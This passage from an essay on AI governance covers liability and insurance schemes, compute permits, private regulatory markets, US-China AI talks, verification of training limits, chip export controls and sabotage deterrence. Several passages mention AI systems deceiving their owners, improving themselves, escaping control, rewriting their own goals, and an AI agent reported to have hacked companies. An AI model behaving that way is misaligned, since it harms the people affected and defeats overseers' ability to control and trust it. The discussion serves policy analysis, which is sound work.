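American courts would probably not award extra damages this large. If the smaller accident did $100 million in damage, the extra damages would be 450 times the harm, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten times the harm or more will rarely be constitutional. Congress or the states might have to authorise such awards, and even a statute could face a challenge. The scheme also works only if a smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, because otherwise the courts have no case in which to award the extra damages.

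Liability rules also differ in what a victim has to prove. Amodei favours making companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care, but reasonable care is hard to define for a technology that changes every few months. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that a defective product caused the harm. A new European directive applies this standard to software from 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but only individuals can claim under it, so a bank or hospital hacked by an AI agent would have to rely on other law.

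### What insurers will cover

Insurance could add credibility to a developer's promise to pay, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has reason to inspect the developer first. In 2025, the startup Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a chatbot or other AI tool performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, offered up to $50 million in coverage to businesses whose AI agents pass its audit.

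Other insurers were pulling back from covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times had also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million, which is small compared with the claims it might face.

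Insurers have good reason to hesitate to cover AI errors, because one flaw can cause many claims at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim over an AI error. An insurer that covers them all expects to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than $130 million. But if every business uses the same model, and one flaw has a 1 percent chance a year of causing all 10,000 claims together, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion at once.

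Robin Hanson, who had argued that people should rely on law to live safely among robots, proposed compulsory insurance in a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself suddenly and escapes control.) Developers would be strictly liable for certain harms, and the damages would multiply for each of eight warning signs that contributed, such as an AI deceiving its owners, improving itself or stealing property. His formula is

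damages = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ,

where *H* is the harm, *N* is the number of warning signs, and lawmakers choose *M* and *F*. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3, a $10 million accident with no warning signs costs the developer $11 million. The same accident with four of them costs $891 million. Developers would have to carry insurance so that they could pay.

Like Weil's proposal, Hanson's would make small accidents expensive for developers, so the incentive to be careful doesn't depend on a large accident happening first. His rule has the advantage that lawmakers can set the multiplier in advance, so an insurer can estimate what it might owe. The insurer can then charge more to cover a model that deceives people in tests, which gives the developer a financial reason to fix the problem. However, the list of warning signs would need to be right, and lawyers would fight over whether an AI had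 "deceived" anybody.

Insurance can't cover the largest disasters. In the earlier example, victims would need $900 billion beyond the developer's own $100 billion. The broker Aon estimated in 2025 that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion in combined capital. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Its nuclear operators share a pool of roughly $16 billion for accidents, and the law caps their liability at that amount.

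### Permits for computing power

A government could also cap the computing power used for training and let developers trade permits, as power plants traded sulphur dioxide allowances. The permits would go to the developers who could use them most profitably, so officials would not have to judge which models were worth training. No government has adopted such a scheme, and the comparison with pollution is flawed in at least two ways.

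Congress cared mainly about total emissions of sulphur dioxide, whereas the danger from AI probably depends more on the most capable model. Suppose a government gives ten developers one permit each for 10²⁶ operations. Without trading, no developer can use more than that to train a model. If one developer buys all ten, it can train a model with 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many, while total computing stays within the cap. The government could also limit the size of each training run, but then most of the reduction in danger would come from that limit rather than from the permits.

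A unit of computing power also goes further each year as training methods improve, whereas a ton of sulphur dioxide does about the same damage. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow as much progress as a cap eight times as large would have allowed at the start. Hot Air reports that Amodei would rather block models based on their capabilities than cap computing power.

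Compute permits might still help share out a limited supply, for example during a slowdown in which the government had already decided how much training was safe.

### Buying oversight

Gillian Hadfield, who modelled law without a central enforcer with Weingast, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed using a market for the regulation itself. Their *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023) starts from the problem that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. Their scheme would work as follows:

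1. A government decides what outcome it requires, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private companies or non-profits design ways of achieving it and apply for a licence to act as regulators.
3. Every AI developer must choose one of the licensed regulators and pay for its services.
4. That regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and checks that they meet them.
5. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any whose clients fall short.

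Private regulators would compete to achieve the required outcome at the lowest cost, so they would have reason to invest in better tests. One might inspect a model's internal workings, while another might monitor its behaviour in use. Like markets generally, this arrangement suits parties with divergent values because a developer can choose the approach it finds least objectionable. But everyone still has to accept the government's decision about how much risk is tolerable.

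Competition among private regulators could also lower standards, because a developer wants the cheapest regulator that will let it pass. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes, which works well if accidents are frequent enough to compare. The government can compare two regulators whose clients had 50 and 90 accidents last year, but if neither regulator's clients have had a catastrophe, it learns almost nothing about which regulator is better at preventing one.

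The market for regulating frontier AI would also be very small. If three regulators shared six developers who paid equal fees, the average regulator would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. That would make regulators hesitant to fail a developer.

Amodei's June essay mentions regulatory markets as one way to organise testing, and Anthropic's framework addresses "evaluator shopping". Agencies could rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. Evaluators would then have no reason to please the developers they test. But this would also remove much of the competition between evaluators, since they could no longer win business by finding a cheaper method. Agencies would have to use the ratings to reward good methods instead.

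### How to pay a private regulator

In *Both Eyes Open: Vigilant Incentives Help Regulatory Markets Improve AI Safety* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied how a government might pay private regulators. In their model, developers choose whether to be safe, and regulators choose whether to invest in good detection. Both groups gradually copy whichever choices have earned the most. The government can pay regulators a bounty each time they catch unsafe conduct. Or it can pay them by default and withhold the money when it finds they missed something they should have caught, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive.

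A bounty sounds like the better way to encourage effort, and a simplified example shows why it may not be. Suppose a diligent regulator spends 2 on its inspections, while a careless one spends nothing and catches only one unsafe developer in five. Developers learn which kind of regulator they have. They behave safely under the diligent one and cut corners under the careless one. The payment is 6 in either scheme, and for now the government always discovers a missed breach. A regulator's average profit is then:

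| | Diligent regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | −2 | 1.2 |
| Payment withheld after a missed breach | 4 | 1.2 |

Under the bounty, a diligent regulator loses money because it deters its clients from breaking the rules and then has nothing to report, while a careless regulator survives on the violations it occasionally catches. The vigilant incentive makes diligence profitable.

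The government must still look for breaches that private regulators miss. The fewer it finds, the more often a careless regulator keeps its payment. In this example, carelessness is more profitable if the government finds less than 42 percent of the missed breaches. The government also has to check developers who seem to be behaving well, since those are the ones a careless regulator has passed. A government without the expertise to do this can't fix the problem by hiring private regulators, no matter how much it pays them.

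The result also depends on developers adjusting their behavior to their regulator. If they all behaved safely out of habit, a careless regulator would earn 6 and a diligent one 4, so standards would slip until some developer took advantage of the lax oversight.

### California's attempt

California's SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, came closest to putting the idea into law. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and withdraw the licence of any that did its job badly, as in Hadfield and Clark's proposal. But participation would have been voluntary for developers, and each private body would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, so nobody would have set a common outcome for the regulators to compete to achieve.

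The bill instead encouraged developers to seek certification by offering them a defence against claims for injury or property damage. In the example of the company worth $100 billion, a certificate that blocked every claim would be worth up to $1 billion, the company's entire expected loss. The company would pay well for the easiest certificate to get, and once certified, it would have no financial reason to spend more on preventing the disaster than the certifier required. Anthropic's framework rules out any such protection.

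A second, more modest bill, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, without requiring any developer to hire an auditor. Neither bill became law in 2025, when California enacted SB 53, which left developers to write their own frameworks.

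## Coordination between governments over AI

A law that makes American developers wait before they use a new model in research does not bind a developer in China. To limit AI everywhere, governments have to negotiate with one another, as they did over whaling and nuclear weapons, with no authority above them. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what its developers could build.

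### What the governments want

The American government wants to stay ahead in AI. Introducing his administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also called for testing the most capable models for risks to national security. In November 2026, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.

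China's government wants technological self-reliance and a larger say in the world's rules. Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited the country's progress to self-reliance and called for "open and inclusive" development. UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development* reports that she has also called AI a common asset of humanity and warned against closed blocs. China's July 2025 action plan on global AI governance gives the United Nations a central role.

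Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to improve healthcare and create jobs, but his first demand is that people keep control of it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and protect health, safety and basic rights. The European Commission also wants computing power in the EU, and its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

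Some of these aims conflict outright, because the United States and China cannot both lead. The Chinese economist Cui Fan told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its own technological advantage. China has little reason to accept that arrangement permanently.

Other aims overlap: all four governments want people to remain in control of AI, and neither the United States nor China wants a war caused by a misunderstanding. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that either country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. It also says that neither would benefit if small groups could make biological weapons.

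Governments' positions on global AI governance are partly compatible. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejects "a globalist scheme of control", while China favours governance through the United Nations. They disagree about who should write rules for everyone, but two governments can compare safety tests or report accidents to each other without resolving that question. The European Union's AI Act also conflicts less with American military aims than it might seem to, because it exempts systems used only for defence.

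### What they had agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that nobody had explained what each side would tell the other.

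In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

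Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In a single sentence, he applied the rule first to "any military decisions" and then ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires faster than a person can react would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

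VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Habit alone does not explain the omission, because on the same day the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

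On 20 November Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with China, though in September he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content or timing. In December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

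Britain is trying to bring in more countries. It leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit that November. Burnham proposes four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish draft international standards before the G20 met in Miami in mid-December. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until late 2027 to act (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The United States may be the main obstacle, since Stan reports that it has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

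### Two refusals to slow down

Neither the United States nor China has accepted the case for slowing AI development. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. When American executives called for a slower pace in September, the Chinese foreign ministry responded by warning against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises China's government on AI, said that "development is paramount."

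These refusals could have two explanations. A government in the restraint game would like everyone to slow down but fears being exploited, so inspections might change its mind. But some officials may think that slowing down would be a mistake even if everybody did it. Suppose a government values mutual pushing at 3 and mutual restraint at 2 because it expects large benefits and little danger. Only evidence about the danger, not inspections, can persuade it to hold back, so the difference is one of belief rather than values.

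Both seem to play a part. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, says AI is an engineering system that people built, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and he wants evidence and markets to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. Fudan CGAIG's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic published its June proposal for a coordinated pause three days after filing to sell shares. But Gao would accept limits on systems that could rewrite their own goals, which is close to what worries Burnham, so the Chinese and British positions may be closer than the slogans suggest.

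### Red lines and shared tests

A declared red line is the easiest form of agreement to reach. The November understanding follows a precedent from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. A breach of that commitment would be harder to detect than a breach of the norm against using nuclear weapons, which everybody would notice, because nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it.

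Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments specify which decisions people must make. He says China's army wants AI in order to act faster than its enemies, so a rule that slows decisions would work against that aim. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch requires little sacrifice, because no leader is eager to give that decision away. The understanding is therefore most believable where governments have the least to give up, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted.

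The incident channel could do more, because it helps both sides even if they remain rivals. Suppose AI agents running in the United States disrupt a Chinese port, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered the attack. Suppose Washington would report 80 percent of real accidents within a day, but would falsely report only 40 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A report of an accident lowers Beijing's suspicion to about 18 percent, while silence raises it to about 56 percent.

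This works only if both governments know what they are supposed to report. Otherwise, Washington's silence may only mean that it did not think the event qualified. Gong therefore wants the two countries to align their definitions first. A government also can't report what its companies haven't told it, and Google took four months to disclose that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies.

Sharing tests for AI models resembles the common-rule game, since both countries gain from using the same tests even if each prefers its own. They could share ways of detecting whether a model deceives its users without revealing how capable their best models are. Keeping capabilities private would also avoid the problem in the race model, where developers become reckless when they learn how close their rivals are.

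American and Chinese institutions may be poorly matched, however. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts to talks in Geneva in 2024 while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade. The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each side needs bodies able to evaluate models and speak with authority. It expects one or two years of work to produce several technical and diplomatic channels rather than a single arms-control treaty.

 

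A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and that the two governments don't trust each other either. Rawls would have called official cooperation on those terms a modus vivendi, an agreement that lasts only while it serves both sides' interests.

### What inspectors could check

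A treaty that limited training would need verification, because each side would fear that the other was cheating. Inspectors could look at three things.

| What they check | How | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers' sales records, serial numbers, visits, signals that limit where a chip can be | Smuggled chips and chips that a country makes itself |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, heat, visits | Small or disguised sites |
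| Training runs | Security features in chips, monitoring devices, interviews with staff | Unproven devices and undeclared sites |

Inspectors' main advantage is that large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations, about what a leading model now takes, would need roughly 290,000 H100s for 100 days. With cooling, the chips would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces.

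A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. A larger run will also become easier to hide if the computing needed to reach a given standard keeps halving every eight months. At that rate, in two years about 36,000 chips and 50 megawatts would do a job that now needs eight times as much computing.

The best AI chips are traceable because very few companies can make them. Even so, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A nearby server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded query and timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond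 or less means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Smugglers can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, though they might extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from another machine.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do it. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think governments could eventually use these approaches to verify rules on large-scale AI, but warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the tools.

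A monitoring device could keep a tamper-proof record of a data centre's work, and inspectors could re-run random samples of that work on a machine that both sides trust. If a developer hides a forbidden run in 2 percent of the record, 200 samples have a 98 percent chance of including part of it. Sampling cannot find a run in an undeclared building, so inspectors would also need to count chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is more optimistic, concluding that governments could verify many significant agreements without speculative advances in technology. Fudan CGAIG is more doubtful. It argues that developers can train models covertly in private data centres, that outsiders can hardly detect better algorithms, and that no independent body exists to check. It also notes that eight American firms agreed in May to put their AI on classified military networks,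 which Chinese inspectors will not be allowed to see.

A limit on training compute set near the frontier would be much easier to police than a stricter one, but it would prevent much less. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a strict limit, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, the equivalent of two ordinary servers. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so the registration rule leaves a wide margin, but inspectors would have to keep track of a very large number of small sites.

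### Chips as leverage

The United States already restricts access to computing power without a treaty. Its export controls let China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but nothing more advanced. Chinese companies could still get around these controls by renting better chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule intended to prevent this, which took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026).

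Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre changes how it uses them (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the earlier assumptions, that many chips would take more than a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations and about a century to complete one of 10²⁷.

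Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for qualifying American companies (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover computing services and had backed a bill to extend its authority.

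Chips give the United States leverage over China's AI development only if it offers to sell them in return for restraint. Suppose access to American chips is worth 1.5 to China. If the United States sells them only while China holds back, China gets 2.5 by pushing ahead alone, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. If the United States refuses to sell them no matter what China does, China gets 2.5 by pushing ahead and 1.5 by holding back, so it gains 1 by pushing ahead. The American controls are closer to the second case, because Washington has not publicly offered chips in return for slower development.

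The controls could still make the race safer by widening the American lead, but the hostility they cause could outweigh this benefit. In the race model with full information, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity towards its rival. If the controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but the resulting hostility raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, aisafetychina quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who similarly argues that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the more insecure both may become.

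*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Two Chinese ministries opposed it (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Using leverage also weakens it. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. China has its own leverage in rare-earth minerals and has restricted their export.

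### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed making trade conditional on how countries regulate AI. An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country enforces them on its developers. It would certify countries rather than companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how governments oversee their airlines. Members would refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

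The scheme is structured like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, so it needs enough members before it attracts more. Suppose enforcing the standards costs a country 4, and losing access to every foreign customer would cost it 10. If members account for a quarter of its foreign market, staying out costs only 2.5. If they account for nearly half, staying out costs more than 4, so the country joins. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and adding the European Union and Britain brings the share to nearly half. On these figures, the three together could draw in most smaller countries, but the United States could not do it alone.

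Customs officers would struggle to tell which goods relied on uncertified AI, because almost any design or invoice might have involved it. A certifier would also find it hard to fail the United States or China, which have the most important developers and are the hardest countries for others to stop trading with. The proposal leaves out military AI because Trager and colleagues doubted that states would accept outside oversight of it.

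The American chip rule uses one part of this idea. The Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. But the United States sets the standard to serve its own security, so countries that comply get no say in it.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states may restrain one another without norms, treaties or trade. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first by covert hacking and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. Each state would therefore expect such an attempt to fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

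The threat of sabotage can deter a government even if the sabotage might fail. In the restraint game, when B holds back, A gets 4 by pushing ahead and 3 by holding back too. If B has more than a one-in-four chance of wrecking A's project and leaving A with nothing, A does better by holding back.

It is harder to tell whether B would really attack. Suppose losing the race would do B 10 units of harm, an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing that, and B expects retaliation to do it 4 units of harm. If A would otherwise win, the attack prevents 5 units of harm on average, so B should attack only if it is at least 80 percent sure that A is about to win. If A could rebuild quickly, so that the attack had only a 30 percent chance of preventing defeat, B should not attack even if it were certain that A was about to win, and A would have little reason to fear an attack.

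Critics have focused on these doubts. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to tell how close their rivals were to superintelligence. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers with a model that needed relatively little computing power. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) objects that nuclear deterrence had a clear trigger, whereas no obvious event marks a bid for dominance through AI. A state might therefore attack too late, or attack a harmless project.

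Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work with imperfect information and imprecise red lines. That was true of parts of the Cold War, but false alarms also came close to causing disaster. Threats of sabotage may well make governments more cautious, but they are a poor substitute for verification, because a state that relies on them needs to know much the same things as a treaty inspector and has fewer ways of finding out.

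### How many states must agree

In Barrett's model, few states hold to a demanding treaty. This may matter less for AI than for the climate. Suppose a state that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A treaty between two states is then stable, because each gains 1 and would get nothing if it left, since the other would stop restraining itself too. If only the United States and China can train the most dangerous models, a treaty between them would be enough.

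One reckless AI developer might be enough to cause a disaster. Damage to the ozone layer, by contrast, accumulates, so a small violation does only a little harm, and instruments can detect the chemicals in the air. The number of states able to develop advanced AI will probably grow as training gets cheaper, which would make an agreement harder to sustain. If each state independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement, two states will both keep it about 90 percent of the time, but ten will all keep it only about 60 percent of the time.

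AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly make agreement harder. Companies earn money from the same chips that could train a dangerous model, whereas warheads have no commercial use. A trained model is easier to steal than plutonium, because a thief can copy it in hours without physically removing anything. But frontier training still depends on a supply chain with very few advanced chip makers, so governments could start by counting the chips those companies produce.

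The most serious difference may be that nobody knows where the danger from AI begins. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment avoided a disaster only when they knew its threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham it was "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun human control. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned in Hong Kong that even a leading developer may not be able to foresee when its model will exceed its limits, according to The Free Press Journal.

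Governments can agree on a limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run or a ban on AI that builds its successor without supervision. Inspectors then know what to look for. But slightly exceeding the limit may do no visible harm, so a state has no reason of its own to stop there, as it would at a known threshold for catastrophe. A cap on computing power also goes out of date as training methods improve, which favours short agreements. Fearon's work on bargaining suggests these would also be easier for Washington and Beijing to reach.
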